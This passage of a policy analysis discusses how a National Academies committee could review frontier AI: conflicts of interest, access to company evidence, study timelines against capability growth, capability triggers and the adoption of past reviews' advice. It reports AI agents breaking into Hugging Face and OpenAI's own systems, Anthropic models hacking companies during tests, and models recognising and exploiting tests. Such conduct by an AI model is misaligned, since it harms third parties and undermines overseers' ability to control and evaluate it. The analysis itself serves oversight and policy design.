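Members must also disclose any publication from the past five years that takes a position on a central issue. The sponsor's employees face a separate test. If the Commerce Department paid for the study, a scientist from its AI testing centre might qualify with unique expertise and no part in the related policy decisions, but a senior official who made policy would not.

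The Academies revised their conflict-of-interest rules in 2017 after it emerged that committee members had not disclosed ties to industry, as Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the federal government, still called their definition of relationships too narrow and warned of "potentially gaping loopholes". The last row of the table looks like such a loophole, because a professor who receives a grant without restrictions may still hope for another.

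In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) favour a stricter rule for people who evaluate AI companies, which would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company directly or whose immediate family does. They also note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, so a strict rule would leave fewer experts to choose from. For a study this contentious, the Academies should probably accept a smaller pool and ask members to sell their AI shares before joining.

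The committee can still learn from people inside the companies without giving them a vote. Company engineers can testify, answer written questions, or run a test while members watch. They cannot see the draft, because drafts stay confidential. The National Academies may appoint someone with a conflict of interest only when they cannot find a qualified, available person without one. They must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the report, as they did in an appendix to *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018). An AI committee should rarely need this exception, since former employees without shares can supply much of the same knowledge.

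### Recording dissent

Every author must approve the text, so any member can hold up a report. Often the easiest way to win over the last objector is to make a sentence vaguer. The Academies' review guidelines include no separate procedure for written dissent. The published summaries of private meetings have to list the topics and the members present, but not who disagreed with whom. Readers are therefore unlikely to hear of a disagreement that the report leaves out.

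Members could rate each disputed claim anonymously before and after discussing it, and publish both sets of ratings with their reasons. The secretary could then see how many members doubted a particular test and whether the discussion changed their minds.

### What the committee needs to see

The committee needs more than published papers, because companies test models for months before release and don't publish most of their records of what went wrong. It can get more evidence in several ways.

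| Evidence | How the committee could see it | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Members or testers they hire work on a company's premises | Whatever the access agreement allows |
| Unreleased models | Government testers share their results | Results that are neither classified nor covered by a promise to the company |
| Incident records | A company supplies logs and staff voluntarily | Whatever the company's terms allow |
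| Incident records | A committee of Congress subpoenas them and passes them on | Whatever the committee of Congress agrees to release |
| Classified material | Members with security clearances attend closed briefings | A public version without the secret details |

To protect secrets, the law lets the Academy close a meeting and withhold documents if the Academy, not the company or the agency, determines that they contain exempt matter. The Academy must then publish an abbreviated report that leaves that matter out. A company can still refuse to hand anything over, so it will want to know beforehand what the Academy would treat as a trade secret.

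As in the encryption study, members with security clearances could tell the public how much the secret evidence mattered. Here, that evidence would be the results of the classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Members without clearances would have to approve conclusions that rested partly on evidence they had not seen. The committee should draw few such conclusions and label them clearly.

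### The METR investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

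The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. This left out related behaviour during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not assess how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs would help. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

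The investigators had two days at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It let them read the logs only in its offices. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said that their view changed a lot over those days. She said they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, so a committee that stopped after the original two days would have published a poorer account without knowing it.

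OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added 1,196 more, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. To look for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A committee should do the same check, although this one relied on messages that also came from OpenAI.

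Other limits were harder to work around. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to another OpenAI model, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

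METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they said it had not. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some judgments in the drafting. Academy members would feel less of this pressure, because their committee dissolves after it reports and they don't need another invitation.

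### Better and worse terms

Publication rights vary greatly between arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a review it published in May 2026. METR states that the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let the group put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

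Reviewers can also have deep access and still produce almost nothing useful to the public. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke with some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers were not free to reveal what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

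In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months. thezvi reproduces the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

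These terms are a reasonable minimum for an academy committee, but other parts of the agreements would be unsuitable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound, because a company that could turn away committee members would in effect be choosing who judged its evidence.

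The access the committee needs also depends on its question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study the training data to find out why agents misbehave. This could take weeks or months. Judging whether a test is reliable could require less access, perhaps to a few unreleased models and the complete results of the company's own tests.

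### Who should pay and who should set the access

Kalkar and colleagues examine both questions for independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies of experts that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. They want the law to make companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid for their own ratings, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

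An academy study avoids most of this problem because a sponsor pays for it, but the cost of computing could bring the problem back. The free credits METR received for six days of work were worth about $400,000, which is a large sum when an academy study usually costs a few million dollars at most. A committee that could not afford its own tests would depend on the companies' generosity, so the sponsor should budget for the tests.

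Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write a plan before testing begins, naming the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed. An oversight body would check that the requests for evidence were proportionate. The company could propose alternatives, and an arbitrator would settle any disagreement with a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

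All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a well-funded market for evaluators. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. But an academy committee could use the planning method immediately, by publishing a list of the evidence it wants and recording what each company supplied.

The law that orders the study could also require frontier developers to meet the committee's reasonable requests. It could name an official or a judge to settle disputes, and limit redactions to real security risks and trade secrets. If Congress did none of this, the committee would have to rely on embarrassing companies that refused its requests, by stating in its report what each had refused and which conclusions the committee could not reach as a result.

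## Finishing before the findings are out of date

Getting evidence from companies, settling disagreements and answering reviewers all take time, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. Most of the official reviews of AI took between nine months and almost four years.

| Review | Requested or begun | Published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies' jobs study | 1 January 2021 | 21 November 2024 | Almost 47 months |
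| National Security Commission on AI | 2018 | March 2021 | More than two years |
| Academies' biology study | 30 October 2023 | 14 March 2025 | 16½ months |
| Gladstone plan | October 2022 | February 2024 | About 16 months |
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | November 2023 | January 2025 | About 14 months |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | February 2025 | February 2026 | About 12 months |
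| UN panel's preliminary report | 26 August 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 10 months |
| California working group | September 2024 | June 2025, after a draft in March | About 9 months |
| Academies' cybersecurity consultation | Not stated | 24 June 2026 | Unknown |

The National Academies give no start date for the cybersecurity consultation. It came from a programme that aims to deliver advice in "weeks to a few months", according to their *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges* page. The reference list includes an article updated on 25 May, 30 days before release, so the authors were still adding evidence near the end.

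An ordinary consensus study takes slightly less than three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*. The jobs study took longer than that, and the biology study took less time.

### Where the months went

Much of the delay came before the committees began hearing evidence. The first outside speakers the National Academies list for the jobs study, including Eric Schmidt and Jack Clark of Anthropic, appeared on 6 July 2022, 18 months after Congress ordered the work. The last spoke on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The members met in person the following March and kept reading new research, but the report came out almost two years after the last listed presentation.

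The biology committee lost less time. The National Academies held the committee's first public meeting nearly eight months after the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called for the study, and the committee finished less than nine months later.

Staffing may explain part of the difference. The National Academies list eight staff for the biology study and three for the jobs study, one of whom worked on it only until the end of 2023. Two cases can't prove that more staff made the work faster, but a sponsor in a hurry should ask how many people will work on the study and for how long.

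A sponsor has the most control over the period before the first meeting. If the biology committee had met two months after the order, it could have reported in about 11 months without shortening its discussions or the outside review. The encryption study lost 10 of its 30 months waiting for a contract. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Science Foundation awarded emergency research grants in less than a month instead of the typical 9 to 12, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

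### How much AI can change during a study

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how much AI models improve during such delays. It is the length of task a model can complete 50 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. In May 2026, the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 percent success.

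If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At the four-month rate, an 18-month study spans 4.5 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If models could do one-hour tasks when the committee started, they could do 23-hour tasks, or about three working days, when it reported.

| Length of study | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
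|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |

The lower rate looks cautious. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore more than tripled in 12 months, which is close to the figure in the last column.

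The longer rows are not forecasts, because progress could slow for lack of data or energy, or speed up if AI takes over more AI research. The horizon is also measured mostly on software tasks, and a model that can work on a task 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The 23-hour model in the example is above that limit, so a committee might know that its evidence was old but be unable to tell how far AI had advanced since.

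The age of the evidence at publication matters as much as the length of the study. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence two months before they published, which leaves the evidence behind by a factor of 1.4 at the four-month doubling rate. The biology committee held its last public meeting five and a half months before release, which leaves its evidence behind by a factor of 2.6 unless the members kept up with new results after the meeting. A committee could reduce the gap by writing its chapter on capabilities last.

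### Which findings last

Findings about what AI can do go out of date first. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) prudently introduced the biology committee's finding on virus design with the words "At present", and newer work soon made that finding partly out of date. The committee's advice to keep assessing the risk is still just as useful.

Findings about a test are out of date once the test stops working. Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a committee might approve a test that fails on the next generation of models, even though the test hasn't changed.

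Advice about data and institutions goes out of date more slowly. The jobs committee called for near-real-time tracking, and its long delay in reporting was evidence that such tracking was needed.

Findings about who is liable for harm, what developers must report, who may stop a release and how a company can appeal age the slowest. They depend on legal powers and on who holds the information, which change much less from year to year than the models do. They can also outlast the policy that prompted them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 53 days before the biology study came out. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's AI order of June 2026 resemble tasks in the one he revoked. Advice on which agency should do such work could have been useful to both presidents.

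Legal findings still rest on assumptions about the technology. A rule that developers must report an incident within 72 hours assumes somebody notices it, which becomes less certain when hundreds of agents work together for days. A committee should state such assumptions next to each recommendation. It should also put its findings on capabilities in a separate chapter, with the date of the evidence and the models tested, so that someone can replace that chapter without reopening the rest.

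### Recommendations that wait for a capability

A committee can avoid guessing when a danger will arrive by using an if-then strategy, as the biology committee did in outline. To turn such a strategy into a rule, someone has to specify the test, the tester, the result that counts and the response. For a model that can break into computer networks, the recommendation might read:

If a model breaks into the government's test network without human help in at least three of ten attempts, its developer must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours and limit access to vetted users within 14 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation will run the test before release and after every major upgrade, and will renew the test network every six months. If the test stops working, the access limits will apply to every new frontier model until the Center has a replacement.

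The rule specifies one ability because general scores predict specific dangers poorly. Leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet Bengio and colleagues report that these systems struggle to count the objects in an image. A trigger based on a general score could restrict a model that is bad at hacking and fail to restrict one that is good at it.

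Developers now improve models a great deal after their initial training, so each upgrade requires a new test. A tester who gave the model less computing power than a determined attacker could use would also underestimate its abilities.

The threshold of three successes in ten attempts is invented, but its error rates are easy to calculate. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds half the time would meet it in about 95 percent of tests, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time would meet it in about 7 percent. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but running them would cost more.

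A trigger also has to come early enough for officials to act on it. If they need six months to put a safeguard in place and the relevant ability doubles every four months, they should set the trigger at about a third of the level they fear. If the ability doubles every seven months, they can set it at slightly more than half that level.

Developers would object most to the rule's final sentence, which could restrict harmless models because a government test had failed. But without that sentence, the safeguard would lapse just when nobody could measure the danger, and developers would have less reason to help repair the test.

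### Ways to publish sooner

Every way of publishing faster gives up something that a full consensus study provides.

| Remedy | Time | Depth | Outside review | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | About six months | Less than the final report | Yes, if the Academies publish it | The committee must agree twice |
| Rapid expert consultation | Four to eight weeks to produce | One narrow topic | Yes, but faster | The authors only, with no policy recommendations |
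| Short update between editions | A few months | Recent changes only | Less time for it | Little time to settle disputes |
| Yearly edition | 12 months | Broad | Several groups of reviewers | None on policy |
| Repeated expert meetings | Four to six weeks per cycle | Practical guidance | None proposed | Whatever the participants accept |

**Interim reports** suit a legislature that has to act on a fixed date. A December 2025 U.S. Senate bill on AI and the workforce would require an interim report to Congress after six months, a final report after a year, and a further report within three years of the final one. The first two dates are sensible, although the bill requires the same information and recommendations in both reports, so the interim report could hardly be more limited than the final one. The third date is much too late for findings about capabilities, because the time horizon would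 grow 35-fold in three years even at the slower rate.

The California working group published a full draft after about six months and used the comments to revise it. An academy committee can't do quite the same, because its drafts are confidential. It could publish an interim report, but that report would need a separate outside review, and members who had signed an early conclusion might find it awkward to change their minds.

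Rapid expert consultations began in March 2020, when the Academies set up a standing committee to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. Within a month of its first meeting, the committee had produced 11 consultations under accelerated review, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. A separate network of social scientists produced 18 in three years.

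The whole process can take longer than the four to eight weeks of production. Universities asked the network about COVID-19 testing in the summer of 2020. It held four webinars in October and published its consultation in December, in time for decisions about the spring term. The network also let officials choose the questions, even when researchers thought others were more important. Groves, Bassett and colleagues describe this work in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They helped run the network and judge it favorably, but these practices would also suit expert reviews of AI.

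The format keeps much of the normal review despite its speed. The cybersecurity consultation had five outside reviewers and one overseer, while the jobs study had nine reviewers and two overseers. The lack of a committee is the larger sacrifice. Three authors can say what the evidence shows about a hacking test, but opponents of a law could more easily dismiss three experts than fifteen who had disagreed at the start.

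**Updates and yearly editions** keep one group of experts at work on the same subject. Bengio's team published short "key updates" in late 2025, between its first and second full editions. With doubling every four months, a yearly edition alone would leave an eightfold gap. Each edition also takes a lot of work. The second had more than 30 writers, and planning took about half the year. The writers didn't have to agree on policy because they made no recommendations, but that lack of recommendations would be a serious shortcoming for a Congress choosing between safeguards.

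**Repeated expert meetings** are the least formal remedy. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes cycles of four to six weeks in which practitioners would examine how well AI finds flaws in software, then write guidance for the operators of power grids and similar systems. This is a good way to decide what to repair next month, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the government may shut down a company's research.

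A study of the three capabilities proposed earlier could combine these methods. If Congress ordered it in March 2027 and the committee first met by the end of May, a rapid consultation could describe current models' capabilities by late summer. The committee could publish its main report, on triggers, duties and powers, in February 2028 if it worked at the biology committee's pace. A commission with an April 2028 deadline could still use that report. After that, a standing panel could replace the chapter on capabilities every six months and state which triggers models had reached.

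Companies may delay this schedule by being slow to agree on access to their evidence, so the Academies should start those negotiations before the first meeting. If a company still hasn't supplied its evidence by the end of 2027, the committee should publish on time and leave that evidence for the first update.

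## Getting recommendations carried out

A panel can keep its findings current for years without anyone acting on them. Of the official AI reviews, only the California working group's has had most of its main proposals become law, in a statute that names the group. The other reviews have had smaller effects, or effects that are hard to trace.

### How to tell whether a review made a difference

A government has clearly taken up a recommendation if it did what the reviewers proposed, did it after they proposed it, and credited them.

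Some policies that resemble an expert review's advice were adopted before the review, so they can't be counted as its successes. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gives trusted partners early access to the most advanced models and sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Academies' cybersecurity consultation, which discussed controlling access to such models and called for operators to share what they learn about threats, came out on 24 June. Similarly, a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the California group wanted them to disclose how they acquire it. Governor Newsom signed that law in September 2024, before he asked the group for advice.

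If a policy matches a report's recommendation but doesn't credit the report, the match may be a coincidence, because many people recommend the same measures at about the same time. Credit is still imperfect evidence of influence, since a politician can cite a respected report to defend a decision already made, and an official can use a report's idea without crediting it.

Shared numbers can reveal that kind of borrowing. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft puts binding duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's frontier AI law uses the same three figures, and two teams are very unlikely to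 have chosen all three independently. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper also think the draft drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some of the California group's advice may therefore have reached Congress through a state law, without anyone in Washington citing the group.

### Five reviews compared

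| Review | Recommendation | What happened | Credit to the review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security commission | Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, with allies | Controls from October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed | Unclear | Adopted |
| National security commission | $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Spending stayed far lower | – | Not adopted |
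| National security commission | Technology council led by the vice president | No president created one | – | Not adopted |
| California working group | Disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Adopted |
| California working group | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | SB 53 requires developers only to describe any outside evaluation | Yes | Partly adopted |
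| Gladstone plan | Licences and a cap on training compute | No law | – | Not adopted |
| Academies' jobs study | Near-real-time tracking of AI's effects on work | A federal plan of July 2025 called for studies, mostly of existing data | None found | Partly adopted |
| Academies' biology study | If-then monitoring of biological AI tools | Some government testing, but no published triggers | None found | Unknown |

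The National Security Commission on AI made its advice easy to adopt. It published recommendations while it was still working, so Congress could put several into the defence act that became law two months before the final report. The final report included draft legislation, which spared congressional staff much of the work of turning ideas into law. Congress then required the Pentagon, in the next defence act, to report which of the commission's recommendations it intended to carry out.

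None of this helped with the commission's most expensive and disruptive ideas, because draft text cannot supply billions of dollars or persuade a president to reorganise the White House. The export controls did go ahead, but many other people had called for them, and later decisions loosened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

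### Why California acted

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In January 2025 he introduced a narrower one, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers but did not require safety plans. He added rules on safety plans and incident reports in July, the month after the working group's final report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Its opening findings credit the group, and his office presented the law as a response to the group's advice.

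SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The group had raised the possibility of protecting workers who report that kind of failure, and the law now protects them. The law is weaker on third-party evaluation. Developers must describe any role outside evaluators played but don't have to use them, and researchers who test models without permission gained no new protection.

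The group deserves only part of the credit, since the vetoed bill already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It probably had the most influence on the governor, who had rejected the earlier bill, had asked for advice himself, and could now sign a milder bill that followed that advice. Few of the other reviews had a sponsor who would face such a decision so soon.

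Wiener won a seat in the US House in November 2026. He wants federal rules on transparency, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Licences and compute limits

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits for new models. This is nearly the opposite of the Gladstone plan. Several bills have come closer, but none has become law.

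- An earlier Senate bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented cloud computing.
- Another bill would have the Energy Department test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It uses compute to decide which models to test, and sets no ceiling on it.
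- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. It defines superintelligence mainly by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or staying in operation when people try to shut it down.

Within weeks of ruling out licences, the administration began deciding who could use particular models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers. According to Lau and colleagues, officials at first demanded that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

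This should not count as adoption of the Gladstone plan, because Congress created no agency and the administration set no compute limit. But it shows why a licence needs a stated standard of evidence, since developers had to satisfy officials without knowing what evidence would be enough.

### The two Academies studies

The jobs committee's call for better tracking has had some follow-up. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked the labour and statistics agencies to study AI's effects on jobs, largely with data they already collected. The draft Great American AI Act would add research programmes on the same subject. But private companies still decide whether to share their payroll and hiring data. The Census Bureau was also asking firms about AI before the committee reported, and by 2025 concern about jobs was so widespread that officials had little need for the committee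 to suggest this research.

The biology study lost its original sponsor before it was finished, when President Trump revoked the order behind it. The White House officials who had briefed the committee left with the old administration. The new administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute, one of the two bodies the committee had asked to do the monitoring.

The 2025 plan directed the renamed body to evaluate frontier models for biological and other risks. The June 2026 order is narrower, because its classified tests measure only a model's skill at cyberattack. A model that could design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a "covered frontier model". The committee also addressed its recommendations to the Defense Department, which may have adopted the triggers in secret.

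### Other reviews

The 2024 House task force is more clearly linked to federal legislation than either Academies study. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the draft Great American AI Act builds on the task force's recommendations by giving the government's AI testing centre a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte co-led the task force and co-wrote the draft, so the recommendation had an advocate who could introduce a bill.

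The four senators' roadmap mostly passed questions to committees, and Congress has not enacted a frontier safety law since. Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations. Legislators might still use their evidence, but measuring that would require searching speeches, hearings and bill findings.

### The June order

Before the voluntary 30-day review, developers may ask the National Security Agency whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Several of the expert reviews include the idea of testing before release, but the order cites none of them.

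The order gives nearly every task to a named official or agency, with a deadline of 30 or 60 days. The clearinghouse for software flaws was due by 2 July, and the White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared a draft with AI companies by 27 July, but that no public version existed at the end of the month. None had been found by early December. Outsiders can tell that officials did much of the work roughly on time, but can't judge whether the standards are any good.

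### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would turn much of the California group's advice into federal law. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and notify a new under secretary of commerce of critical safety incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office. Independent organisations licensed by the under secretary would also assess the largest developers.

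The bill goes further than the California group by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in an emergency. Otherwise it lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to this. The advocacy group also points out that the bill would override state laws permanently, whereas the June draft would have done so for only three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the federal rules turned out weaker, Congress would undo the clearest success any AI review has had.

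Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Her version would override only less strict state laws. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

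### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed one page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the text suggests turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", but mentions no expert review behind the accord.

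The accord's external auditor only partly resembles the third-party evaluation that the California group recommended. The group wanted the public to learn more about safety practices, while the accord has auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The accord also includes no duty to report incidents to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, the arrangement that failed with credit ratings before 2008.

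The companies met members of the White House task force on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The task force's report is due around 1 February, which is too early to judge how well these measures work.

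### What companies do by choice and what states require

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before most of the reviews recommended them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, so in this case the reviewers probably learned from the companies. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will also require published safety plans from 1 January 2027. Smaller developers still mostly choose for themselves.

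In the summer of 2026, incident reporting depended heavily on companies' willingness to disclose. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test systems connected to the internet.

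California may not have required either company to report the break-in. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people face imminent death or serious injury. As enacted, the law mainly covers incidents that injure someone or cause a catastrophe. It also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody, so whether the companies had to report it would have depended on how one read that last category.

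New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The California group advised starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it later. An intrusion by agents into another company's computers is a strong candidate for the wider list. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents, which would settle whether such intrusions must be reported.

Third-party evaluation is the least settled of these practices. METR and other groups have worked inside several companies by invitation, on terms the companies could largely set. Illinois has gone beyond California and New York by requiring safety audits, and California has since passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Having an auditor under the accord will be voluntary. A company that signed the accord could drop its auditor next year without breaking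 federal law, but it would break state law if a state required the audit.

### Writing advice that officials can act on

A committee should address each recommendation to one official with the power to carry it out. The jobs committee offered 28 opportunities to six broad groups, so no one person was accountable if nothing happened. When an action needs both Congress and the Commerce Department, a committee should write a separate recommendation for each.

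It should also check that each recommendation is addressed to a body that exists and is likely to last. The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all its work to the new under secretary but creates that office in one line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The biology committee could have protected its advice against reorganisation by addressing it to the AI Safety Institute "or its successor".

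Each recommendation needs a deadline so that people can tell whether it is late. The June order set one for its clearinghouse, which was 12 days late. The jobs committee's advice has no deadline, so nobody can say whether it is late. For measures that depend on a model's capability, the deadline can be counted from a trigger, such as 14 days after a model passes a specified test.

Draft legal text helps most when a bill is already moving and has room for another section, as the annual defence bill usually does. An academy committee would need a statement of task that asked for draft text, and at least two members with experience of writing statutes. The text can be short. For the power to suspend a company's work, for example, the committee could draft the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk and the list of evidence that would establish it, and leave penalties and appeals to Congress.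 Opponents may attack the wording and dismiss the science along with it, so the committee should put the draft text in an appendix.

The sponsor should have to reply. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The Federal Advisory Committee Act similarly makes the president tell Congress, within a year, what he proposes to do about a public report from one of his own advisory committees. An academy committee falls outside that rule, so Congress would have to create the duty in the law that orders the study. It could read:

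> Within 90 days of receiving the committee's report, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish a reply to each recommendation addressed to the Secretary, with either a date for carrying it out or the reasons for refusing. One year after the report, the Comptroller General shall tell Congress which recommendations the Secretary has carried out.

The Comptroller General heads the GAO, which already tracks whether agencies follow its recommendations. The check should cover results as well as formal compliance, because an agency could announce a test on time and never run it, or a company could hire an auditor and show the auditor very little.

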